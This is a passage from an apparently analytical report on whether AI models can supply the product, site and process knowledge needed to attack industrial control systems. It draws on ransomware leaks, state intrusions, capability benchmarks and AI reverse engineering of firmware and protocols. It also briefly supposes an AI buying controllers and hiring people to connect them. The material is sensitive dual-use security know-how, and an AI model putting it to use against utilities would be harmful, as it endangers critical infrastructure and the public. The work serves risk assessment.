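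Manufacturers don't necessarily have these programs either. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2026) notes that industrial customers generally keep their data private and that even Siemens struggles to get data from outside the company.

### Leaked files

Utilities keep their configurations, drawings and network plans off the open web, but ransomware groups have put some of this material online. They often copy a victim's files and publish them if the victim doesn't pay. *1 in 7 Ransomware Extortion Attacks Leak Critical Operational Technology Info* (Kapellmann Zafra, Hidelbrandt and colleagues, 2022) examines how much operational technology (OT) material these leaks contain.

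Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk* describes how the researchers, who worked for the security firm Mandiant, chose their sample. They counted over 3,000 leaks in 2021 (a Mandiant director later gave the figure as 2,600), of which about 1,300 came from industries likely to use OT. They picked a couple of hundred by skimming file listings and looking for promising signs, such as the victim's line of business. They discarded leaks they couldn't download or open, sorted the rest, and examined about 70 more closely. One in seven of these, or about ten, contained useful OT information.

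The true share of leaks containing OT material could be lower or higher than the ten in 70 that Mandiant found. The sample would overstate the share if Mandiant picked leaks that looked promising. It could also understate it, because the analysts probably missed some documents in the 70 leaks, which came to perhaps 20 to 30 terabytes, according to Mandiant's Nathan Brubaker in The CyberWire's *Implications of data leaks of sensitive OT information* (2022). Even a random sample of 70 would leave a range of about 8% to 24%, or 100 to 320 of the 1,300 leaks. The analysts also stopped searching each leak once they found OT material, so nobody knows how much more the ten contained.

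Some of the leaked material was very detailed. According to B2B Cyber Security, a train manufacturer's leak included administrator credentials and backups of PLC project files, while leaks from two oil and gas companies included network and process documentation with diagrams. Brubaker described one leak with passwords for almost everything, wiring diagrams and documents on the process flow. Another victim was an integrator, a company that sets up control systems for many customers. Brubaker thought such internal documents would help an attacker predict how a change at one point would affect the rest of the process and whether it would set off alarms. So leaks contain some information about how the process works, as well as about the site.

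Leaked OT documents also stay useful for a long time. Mandiant estimated that industrial systems typically last twenty to thirty years, which is longer than Stouffer and colleagues estimated. By either estimate, much of the equipment described in the 2021 leaks is probably still running.

In 2022, the work of reading leaked files gave victims some protection. Mandiant's staff used software to narrow down the material, but people who knew OT still had to go through listings and pictures by hand. The researchers expected most hackers to focus on a few organisations because they lacked resources. An AI that could sort the files reliably would remove much of that limit, so an attacker could search every leak for usable documents rather than just one or two.

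Nobody seems to have repeated the study, though there is now much more to sample. Dragos counted 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* (Dragos, 2026) recorded another 1,140 incidents between April and June, and *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reported a rise of 11% in the third quarter. If one in seven still applied, about 470 of the 2025 victims would have had OT documents leaked. That is only a guess, because not every victim's files end up online. However, Dragos found that criminals were moving from locking files to stealing them and threatening publication, which puts more documents at risk in each attack.

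Contractors are a bigger part of the problem than utilities. In the second quarter of 2026, Dragos recorded 12 ransomware incidents at electric and water utilities and 117 at engineering firms, integrators and makers of control equipment. Claims Journal's *Data Breach at India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant* (2026), a Reuters story, described a leak reported in July that involved a contractor at the plant. The nearly 19,000 files appeared to include blueprints of ventilation and cooling systems, the floor plan of a control room and lists of suppliers, but Reuters couldn't confirm that they were genuine. None seemed to concern the core reactor systems, which a different company supplies, so the leak probably exposed only the parts of the plant this contractor had worked on.

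The published files are mostly on dark-web sites that ordinary web crawlers don't visit, so they are probably missing from most training data. An attacker can still download them without breaking into anything.

### Theft and other routes

An attacker who finds no leak can break in and take the documents. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft has linked to the Chinese government, broke into the network of Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility that serves two towns in Massachusetts. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the group was there from February 2023 until the utility discovered the intrusion that November. Dragos, which was installing a monitoring system at the utility, told SecurityWeek that the intruders were after OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid.

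Dragos (2025) wrote that the compromised information included no sensitive customer data and that the utility changed its network design to remove any advantage the intruders had gained. A new design makes stolen network plans out of date, but the substations are still in the same places and the operating procedures may not have changed much. Dragos (2024) described a theft in early 2023 from an unnamed American water and electric utility, possibly the same one, in which the intruders also took details of how OT equipment was configured.

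A state was willing to spend months inside Littleton's utility, which serves only two towns and is the kind of target that obscurity should protect if it protects any.

Dragos has since seen intruders look for process knowledge too. In 2025, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon used engineers' own software to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what conditions would make a process shut down. Those conditions are among the hardest things to learn about a plant from outside.

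Some intruders don't need to enter the utility's office network. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on an Iran-linked group that copied project files straight from PLCs reachable over the internet. Green and colleagues found that a program read from a PLC may lack the names and comments in the engineer's copy, so this method can yield less information than theft from a workstation.

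According to SANS, engineering firms, integrators and vendors often hold detailed documentation on several industrial sites, and one compromised supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of owners. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* reported that a seller wanted 6.5 bitcoin, just under $600,000, for 139 gigabytes of files about three American power companies. The files supposedly included laser scans of transmission lines and substations, which would show where equipment stands but not how operators control it.

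Attackers can also get information legally. Public tenders are one source, though disclosure rules keep some details out of them. Manufacturers' training courses provide notes and practice on real devices. A second-hand PLC may still have its previous owner's program in memory. These sources probably give an attacker much more information about products than about specific sites, but there are no good figures on how much they reveal.

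Even a complete set of written documents can leave out basic facts about a site. *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) describes giving a language model the technical documentation of a particle accelerator. The collection ran to 1,271 pages and included theses, conference papers, books and 58 files, most of them written by one physicist over 30 years. It still lacked important information such as the naming schemes and the locations of electronics racks. Much of that was in spreadsheets, drawings and databases that the system couldn't yet read, so the researchers wrote some of it out themselves. They were insiders and could look up what was missing, but a thief who had taken only the manuals and reports would have had to obtain the rest separately.

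### Availability by class of system

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured most of these categories. "Public" means anyone can read or buy the information, and much of it is probably in training data. "Private" means it is mostly missing from the open web and from training data, but exists in files that an intruder could steal. "Secret" means only the manufacturer has it in writing, though others may be able to work it out from the product. "Unwritten" means it exists only in people's memories.

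| Class of system | Open standards and general engineering | Product knowledge | Site knowledge | Process knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes in banks and government | Public | Mostly public, in IBM's manuals | Private: the organisation's own COBOL programs | Private in the code; the reasons behind old rules are often unwritten |
| Open industrial protocols | Public, though some standards cost money | Mostly public, in equipment manuals | Private, but newer protocols can reveal part of it to anyone connected | Outside the protocol |
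| Proprietary industrial protocols | Public | Secret, except where someone has decoded a popular one | Private | Outside the protocol |
| PLCs | Public | Manuals public; firmware design secret | Private: the program, with a few examples on GitHub | Partly private, in the program's limits and sequences |
| Utility installations | Public, in textbooks and regulations | Varies with the equipment, as above | Private, and criminals have leaked some of it | Partly private, in procedures and past readings; partly unwritten |

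## How well AI models handle systems rare in their training data

A model trained on little text about a system can fail in three ways. Suppose an attacker asks which memory address in Alder Valley Water's PLC holds the level of the hill tank. The model may be unable to answer, or it may invent an address and state it confidently. If the attacker supplies the contractor's address list, the model may find address 112 but miss a note that the level is in centimetres.

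An attacker can look for the missing document if the model responds that it lacks the information, but may not realise that anything is missing if the model invents an answer. If models often misapply documents they are given, even an attacker who has stolen every file would have trouble with unfamiliar equipment.

### Recalling rare facts

Training reinforces a fact each time it appears, so a model recalls best the facts that thousands of pages state in different words. Later training on other subjects changes the same parameters, so it can weaken the effect of a fact that appeared only once.

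Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on thousands of trivia questions varied with the number of relevant documents in its training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

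People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the model had mostly got them wrong the first time.

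The document counts are rough. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may include only three or four documents that state the fact.

In 2022, making models larger looked like an impractical way to improve their answers to questions about rare facts. Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model had. They also expected little from more varied web text, since facts that were rare in one large collection tended to be rare in the others.

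Developers now have far more text than in 2022, when the largest models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. FineWeb alone has about 15 trillion. If a collection 50 times as large has 50 times as many pages about a particular PLC, the BLOOM trend implies that a model's accuracy on questions about that PLC would rise by about 17 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the trend comes from an old model answering trivia questions.

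### Supplying the missing text

Kandpal and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo, a family of older open models, a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. When an ordinary search program picked three paragraphs instead, the models still improved, especially on rare facts, although the search worked slightly less well for those.

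*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found something similar with dangerous knowledge. Models trained on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats lacked that knowledge, but could use it when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

Similarly, a model used to attack an obscure PLC has been trained on general engineering but not on that product's manual. The experiment suggests that supplying the manual would fill much of the gap, but the researchers already had the right text and only had to put it in the prompt. At Alder Valley, an attacker would have to steal the address list, check that it was current and combine it with other files. Answering a question about a passage is also easier than using a long manual to carry out a procedure in which every step has to be right.

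The type of text also matters. Researchers have tested models on Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua with very little written material, by putting a grammar book in the prompt and asking for translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the book's translated example sentences and its grammar explanations separately, and found that most of the improvement in translation came from the example sentences.

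If manuals work the same way, a model would learn more from sample programs and recorded messages than from pages describing the rules. Stolen project files would then be especially useful, because they contain worked examples from the target site. Examples may help more in translation, though, since a new sentence often reuses words from the example sentences.

### Applying a manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn something new from their prompt and use it to complete tasks. Experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. To stop models from relying on their training, the experts invented material, such as the laws of a fictional country, altered real documents, or used obscure and very recent ones, including new product manuals. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

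With the material, the ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, only slightly more than the 21.2% it solved when set to reason for less time.

These scores understate the models' ability because the grading was strict. An answer had to meet every criterion for its task, and tasks averaged 16.6 criteria each. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks, and about three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule, such as a required format or order of steps, rather than a fact.

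In one of Dou and colleagues' tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given documentation for an invented drone delivery system. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods, using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini noticed that the command didn't exist, but the alternative it wrote left out a mandatory airspace request and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it.

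An attack on an industrial system could fail in the same way. A model might learn from a manual which message stops a pump but miss a sentence forty pages later saying that the controller ignores the message unless an operator has switched it to remote mode. The model would also have to send commands in the right order, because many machines accept some commands only after receiving others. GPT-5.1 met only 68% of the criteria about the order of steps.

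Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods for finding relevant passages, rereading them or checking the answer, but none beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole text by more than one percentage point. They got better results by having the model list the local rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix it. This raised GPT-5.1's share of completed tasks to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%.

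When asked for the rules, GPT-5.1 listed 94% of the ones that graders would check, but it often didn't apply them. An attacker could easily give the same instruction, but the model still failed more than 70% of tasks when given it.

GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks that involved looking up and applying legal rules, which resemble the entries in a reference manual, but only 18.1% of tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment. This suggests that a model could look up an error code more easily than it could work out from the data in Alder Valley's historian that the hill tank empties in nine hours on a hot day.

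An attacker might do better than these scores. Models have improved since GPT-5.1, and those tested in *CL-bench* couldn't run their answers to see whether they worked. Some of the criteria also concerned wording or tone, which make no difference to a PLC. But an attacker might also do worse, because the average input was only about 10,400 tokens, perhaps twenty pages. Many PLC manuals are far longer, and all the models did worse as the material got longer.

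### Guessing

The fictional folders in the ZionSiphon malware were probably a model's guesses. *CL-bench* indirectly measures how willing models are to answer when they should be unsure. Each prompt contained everything a model needed, so a model that failed to find or understand it could have replied that it lacked information. Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.3% of failed answers were refusals, most of which gave that reason. Nearly all the rest were wrong or incomplete answers.

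More than half of the failed answers ignored something in the material, over 60% misused something, and many did both while getting most of the task right, so the figures don't show that models invented an answer in 97% of failures. They do show that a wrong answer seldom comes with a warning, even from the strongest models. Refusals made up 1.4% of GPT-5.1's failures and 1.5% of those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

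Guessing does less harm to an attacker who can check the guess in a manual or test it on a spare PLC. An attacker who has neither and is preparing malware from outside the plant may not discover a wrong guess until the malware fails. Lacking knowledge of the site is therefore a bigger problem than lacking knowledge of a product, because an attacker can buy a common PLC to test on but can't buy a copy of the target plant.

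### Rare programming languages

Programming tests show how models perform when they can check their work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

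Very little public code is written in languages such as Brainfuck and Shakespeare. GitHub has 684,596 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. Sharma and Chopra gave models 80 short problems in each language and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python.

No model solved more than 6.2% of the same problems in any of the esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points. Letting a model see its error messages and try again, up to five times, produced the highest score in the study, 11.2% on Befunge-98. None of the models solved any problem above the easiest level.

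The models had the documentation and still failed, which seems to support the view that scarcity is a real limit. But three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to models working as agents. The agents could run unlimited test programs, keep their files between problems, and submit up to three answers per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took part in both studies.

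| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4 with documentation only | With up to five rounds of error messages | As an agent with unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The model and the problems were the same, so GPT-5.4's low scores in the first study reflected its working conditions more than its training data. Agents did much worse in an earlier test. According to the EsoLang-Bench project page, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 13.8% on Brainfuck, then the highest score in any of the languages.

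The strongest agents succeeded partly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests, then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes and passed. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it generated the code with JavaScript or Rust as it did with Python.

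Rarity still held back the weaker agents. The six agents scored within seven percentage points of each other on a standard test of repairing Python software, but on the esoteric languages their scores ranged from 11.3% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. The weakest still did poorly when given extra test runs. Unfamiliar systems may therefore be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can only use a small or older model, even if they aren't for one using the best models.

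Sharma and colleagues also tried passing on what the strong agents had learned. Written advice hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. With a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, gained almost nothing.

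This suggests that, for industrial systems, a good software library can help an attacker more than a manual. Free libraries already exist for communicating with popular Siemens controllers. If a strong model built one for an obscure protocol, weaker models could probably use it against every site with the same equipment.

Sharma and Chopra attributed the low scores in their first study mainly to scarce training data, though they said proving this would require inventing a language and controlling how much of it a model saw in training. The agents' results in the second study count against that explanation. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages tested, yet it was the worst or joint-worst language for five of the six agents. Once agents could test their programs, how awkward a language was to use seems to have mattered more than how rare it was.

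However, the esoteric languages are much easier to experiment with than a power plant. Their rules are public and complete, a test takes moments, and a wrong program breaks nothing. When Sharma and colleagues limited the number of test runs, Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems. An attacker with a spare PLC can experiment roughly as freely as an agent with unlimited runs, but one who can experiment only on a working plant may get very few tries before an operator notices.

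### Business and industrial code

Languages used in industry are less strange than Brainfuck, which should make them easier for a model. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four other rare languages and found that models could write some correct code from documentation and a few examples, though far less than in common languages. According to Sharma and Chopra's account of the study, examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than any they saw in the languages they tested themselves. In the Pyth study, people also checked solutions written by models and added them to later prompts as further examples.

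*BC-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models repair business software written in a specialised language. GPT-4.1, an older model, fixed about a quarter as many problems as recent models did, and about a tenth as many counting only problems fixed in all five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 11.9 on the stricter measure. Consistency seems to be improving faster than average skill, which would matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt at each site.

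COBOL probably falls between these languages and Python, since little COBOL code is public but manuals and textbooks are easy to find. The AI translations made for COBOL-Coder show that models can write valid COBOL, but they don't show whether models can work out why a bank's program treats certain accounts differently.

Models that write PLC code often lack product knowledge, such as the details of a manufacturer's function blocks. *AutoPLC*, co-written by a Siemens researcher, describes a system that supplies this knowledge from a library of each manufacturer's functions and a collection of annotated programs from earlier projects. The system plans the new program in steps, finds similar past cases, recommends suitable functions and then tests the result in the manufacturer's engineering software.

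This design combines documentation, worked examples and a way to check the result, which helped in the other experiments. An attacker could assemble something similar for a common make of PLC from its manuals and engineering software, but would struggle with a make whose software isn't for sale.

The manufacturer's software can check only whether a program is valid. It would accept a program for Alder Valley that starts the wrong pump.

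## Working out undocumented systems by reverse engineering

An attacker who can't find or steal a manual may be able to work out what it would have contained. Engineers do this for legitimate reasons, for example when they have to connect new software to a controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

### What software, hardware and traffic reveal

An analyst can learn the most about a product from its software. With a copy of a PLC's firmware, the analyst can in principle work out every message the PLC accepts, what it checks before acting on one, and what it does when it loses contact with the control room. But manufacturers compile firmware, translating the programmers' text into processor instructions. This normally discards names, data types and comments, so a line that stops the pump when the tank is full becomes a comparison between two unnamed numbers. *REBENCH* (2026),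 which tested language models on code from 96 software projects, found that they still have difficulty recovering the lost names and data types.

Forescout found that 52% of the control systems in its OT:ICEFALL study compile engineers' site-specific programs into machine code. Anyone who copies such a program from the PLC has to reverse engineer it too.

Analysts can examine a device's hardware to learn which processor and memory chips it uses and what its connectors are for. They often open a device mainly to get at firmware that the manufacturer doesn't distribute. If the device works, they can also send it a message and see what happens. But a PLC on a workbench isn't connected to a plant. An attacker who bought the model that Alder Valley Water uses could learn how to read memory address 112, but not that Alder Valley stores the hill tank's level there.

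Traffic recorded at the site shows which devices communicate, how often, and what form their messages take, but it may not show what a value means in the plant. It also contains only the messages that devices sent during the recording, so a month of traffic might not include an emergency shutdown.

*Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng and Zhao, 2026) shows how much the meaning of network messages depends on other records. At a water treatment testbed, ordinary network software could decode the standard part of the messages but displayed the plant's own readings as one undivided block. A block of 129 bytes can be split into fields in about 10³⁸ ways. Sheng and Zhao's program, which doesn't use a language model, needed 35 minutes of traffic to learn the layout. It correctly identified 35 of 36 changing values at this testbed and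 26 of 28 at a water distribution testbed.

The program worked out what numbers in the traffic meant by matching them to readings in the historian, which were already labeled. At Alder Valley, it might find that a two-byte value falls over nine hours exactly as the historian's "hill tank level" does. An intruder without the historian would see the value fall but wouldn't know what it measured.

The program also identified only one of the six values that stayed constant. An emergency valve that nobody opens would be hard to find this way, though it might matter more to an attacker than most of the changing readings. The method did not cover encrypted traffic, and the layout of the readings depends on how engineers set up each plant.

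### How long it takes people

OT:ICEFALL gives the best estimates of the human effort involved in reverse engineering. CISA (2022) described it as a report on 56 vulnerabilities in several manufacturers' products, all caused by insecure design. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two person-weeks to reverse engineer a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for complex systems that used several. One of the researchers told SecurityWeek that a group could reverse engineer the complex systems in a couple of months, and that the work is "not as difficult as people tend to think".

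He was speaking as a specialist, and a newcomer would take longer. The estimates cover learning to communicate with and exploit the products, but not learning about any plant that uses them. Even so, they suggest that secret protocols are a modest obstacle to attacking one product but a serious obstacle to attacking many. At two weeks each, a hundred simple protocols would take one specialist about four years. At six months each, a hundred complex systems would take fifty years of specialist work, which a state could fund but few criminal groups would.

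The radio standard TETRA shows how long secrecy can last when no one makes a large effort to break it. Police forces, transport companies and utilities use it for voice and data. The European standards body ETSI published most of the standard. But it showed the four encryption algorithms only to radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement, according to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*.

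In *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer (2023) presented the results of reverse engineering TETRA's encryption algorithms, 28 years after ETSI standardised TETRA. The three worked at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch consultancy, with a grant from a non-profit foundation. They found that consumer hardware could break one of the algorithms within minutes. ETSI decided to publish the algorithms only after this work, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

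Some users add end-to-end encryption as a second layer for their most sensitive communications. Its design stayed secret for another two years. Midnight Blue's summary of a talk at OrangeCon (2026) calls the design "quite hard to obtain". The researchers eventually extracted it from a popular Sepura radio, and found critical flaws in the radio while doing so. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that the end-to-end encryption also had weaknesses that could let an attacker decrypt traffic.

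The age of a secret is poor evidence of how well it would withstand a determined attempt, and it becomes worse evidence as attempts get easier. The algorithms stayed secret for 28 years, but perhaps few people tried to work them out, or an intelligence service succeeded long ago and had no reason to say so. There is no comparable figure for OT:ICEFALL, which covered products from several manufacturers, but industrial equipment often stays in service for more than a decade, so some of those protocols had probably been secret for a long time too.

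### AI and compiled programs

AI agents can now reverse engineer many small programs without help. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave models compiled puzzle programs that accept only a correct input, such as a serial number. With five minutes and three answers per puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven.

Agents do worse on harder puzzles. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine models on 88 puzzles from hacking competitions. The best, Opus 4.7, solved 62%, but some of that was memorisation, since models could answer some of the easier puzzles from the descriptions alone. On the harder set, which showed little sign of memorisation, Opus 4.7 solved 48% with the standard prompt and 55% with the best alternatives. An obscure PLC is more like the harder set, because there is no solution online for a model to have memorised.

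Failed agents usually mapped the program's structure but didn't understand what it did. On the harder puzzles, agents recognised the central algorithm in 76% of successful attempts and 46% of failed ones. Giving them more money or rounds, or telling them to persist, turned only 10% to 15% of the failures into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues infer from this that the models lacked competence rather than resources. That inference is a bit hasty. Half of all failures ended because the agent had spent its budget. The larger budget was only $5 instead of $3, and a serious attacker could spend a hundred times as much on one controller.

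In spring 2026, human experts were still clearly better than AI models at one specialised task, analysing programs that use cryptography. In *CREBench* (2026), the best model recovered the hidden answer in 59% of cases and scored 64 out of 100 overall, while the experts scored 92. All the programs used standard algorithms, so a secret algorithm like TETRA's would presumably have been harder.

The software company Quesma tested models on larger programs and also measured false alarms. It hid backdoors in compiled servers and other network software of around 40 megabytes and asked models to find them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro located the backdoor in 49% of cases, but also reported one in 17% of clean programs. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found the backdoor in 46% of cases and raised no false alarms. Quesma judged the approach not ready for production use.

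False alarms are a bigger problem for a defender, who has to investigate each one, than for an attacker with a spare device to test them on.

These tests gave the agents a file, suitable tools and a goal that a computer could check, but someone studying a PLC has to decide what to look for. Benkraouda and colleagues also acknowledge that competition puzzles don't reflect the scale of real firmware. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on PLC firmware.

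AI companies have claimed more than the tests show. In April 2026, Anthropic called its Mythos Preview model "extremely capable" of reverse engineering. Anthropic's staff had the model reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then use both the reconstructed code and the original program to search for vulnerabilities. They reported finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, as well as firmware flaws that let them take control of smartphones.

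Anthropic didn't say how often the model failed or raised a false alarm, and it withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched. The smartphone result is the closest to industrial equipment. But phones use common processors and thousands of researchers have studied them, so the smartphone result is weaker evidence about an industrial controller that few people have studied.

Manufacturers can scramble compiled code to make it harder to analyse. A customer told the security firm Quarkslab in early 2026 that AI had made this pointless. Quarkslab tested agents on programs with increasingly strong protection and concluded that the customer was not right, "but not entirely wrong either".

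Scores from early 2026 probably understate what models can do now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. That trend covers hacking in general, so reverse engineering may have improved faster or slower.

### AI and unknown protocols

*SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model can infer the format of a message. The system runs the software that reads the message and records how that software handles each byte. OpenAI's older o3 model uses these records to divide the message into fields, then labels each field's data type and its function, such as a command or a length. The analysis runs without human help.

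The researchers tested the system on eight well-known protocols, including Modbus, DNP3 and the one Siemens S7 controllers use. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's answers that are right with the share of the correct answers it finds.

| Task | System with o3 | Same system, told not to use prior knowledge | Best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing messages into fields | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
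| Labelling data types | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Labelling functions | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The middle column, where the model was told to ignore what it had learned about the protocol, is directly relevant to scarce documentation. The model could still find where fields begin and end almost as well, but it was much worse at saying what they were for. Scores for function labels stayed nearly perfect for Modbus, which is simple, but fell from 0.64 to 0.35 for the Siemens protocol. This is a crude test, since the model may not fully comply or may also hold back general knowledge that would apply to any protocol.

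An average score can also hide results that are good enough to use. The system analysed ten messages from Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. It scored 0.83 for dividing them into fields, but all its mistakes were in one message. An attacker may need only a few kinds of message, so a system that analyses some correctly and fails on others could be more useful than one that makes a small mistake in each.

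Even if Xu and colleagues' system labelled every field correctly, an attacker could learn that a field contains an integer but would still need knowledge of the site to tell that the integer is the level of a tank. The system works on whole bytes, although industrial devices often pack several on/off states into one byte. It also needs a copy of the software that reads the messages, which for a PLC usually means the firmware.

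### Getting hold of the device

Once an attacker has the firmware, a thousand copies of a model can analyze it at once. Getting the firmware is harder to speed up. Some manufacturers offer it for download, but others lock it inside the chip, and extracting it may take laboratory equipment and a person to use it. For example, specialists needed considerable effort to reach the contents of the Sepura radio, even though the radio was popular.

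Analysts rely on tools that turn machine code into something readable, but these tools may not support a processor that only one old controller uses. An AI could perhaps write the missing tool from the processor's manual, as agents wrote programs to generate Brainfuck code. If no manual survives, the AI would need a working device to experiment on.

Equipment that manufacturers no longer sell may still be available second-hand. The Forescout researcher told SecurityWeek that criminals could buy industrial products on eBay and study them as his team had. But this works only for products common enough to reach the second-hand market.

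An AI could order a controller online and pay someone to connect it to a computer. A repair shop might do this without asking who the customer was. Opening a locked chip would take a specialist, who would be more likely to wonder why. Each purchase also takes days or weeks and leaves records of payment and delivery, so buying hundreds of different products would be slower and more conspicuous than analysing them. There seems to be no published case of an AI obtaining industrial equipment this way.

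An intruder inside a utility's network wouldn't have to buy anything, and could investigate the PLCs there as the agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did. An engineer's computer may also hold the vendor's software and a firmware file, since 62% of the systems Forescout examined accept new firmware over an ordinary network connection. The intruder could study that file without the danger to the plant that comes from experimenting on a PLC while it is controlling equipment.

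### Which kinds of information it can supply

Reverse engineering mainly supplies product knowledge, including the firmware design and protocols that manufacturers keep secret. People could already learn this without AI for any product they could obtain, but it took weeks or months. AI is reducing that time, though nobody has measured by how much for industrial equipment. Open standards and general engineering knowledge are already public, so they seldom require reverse engineering.

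Reverse engineering can supply part of the site knowledge, but only from the site's own material. An attacker who read Alder Valley's PLC program would see that the pumps start when the value at address 112 falls below a limit, and could guess that the value is a level. The program would not show that the maintenance crew had replaced Pump 3 with another make.

Reverse engineering can reveal facts about the physical process only if they are reflected in a program or a reading. Traffic recorded on a hot August day would show the hill tank emptying, and the limits in the PLC's program would show what the engineers wanted to prevent. But while reverse engineering explains how the controller responds to the plant, it doesn't explain how the pipes respond to the controller, so it would not reveal that the main under Mill Street is weak.

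## What past attackers had to learn

Investigators have reconstructed several attacks on industrial sites in enough detail to show what the attackers needed to know, and sometimes how they learned it. These cases can test Green and colleagues' argument that a precise physical attack requires process comprehension. Without detailed knowledge, they wrote, an attacker is unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

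An attacker can't erase a flooded floor or a broken pump the way an intruder in an office network can delete the logs of the intrusion. Unless the damage is instantaneous, the attacker therefore has to hide it from the operators while it happens.

The demonstration used a small test system with two water tanks, where the aim was to flood one tank unnoticed. An attacker had to know which pump and valve to use, where the controller stored their settings, and that the controller had to be in manual mode. The attacker also had to keep the operators' screen showing a normal water level and deal with a separate sensor that reported to a remote control room. Some valves were purely mechanical and let water through in only one direction. Control programs often leave such parts out, so an attacker might learn about them only from an engineering drawing.

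The researchers worked on their own equipment, so the exercise shows what an attacker has to learn but not how long an outsider would take to learn it.

### Stuxnet

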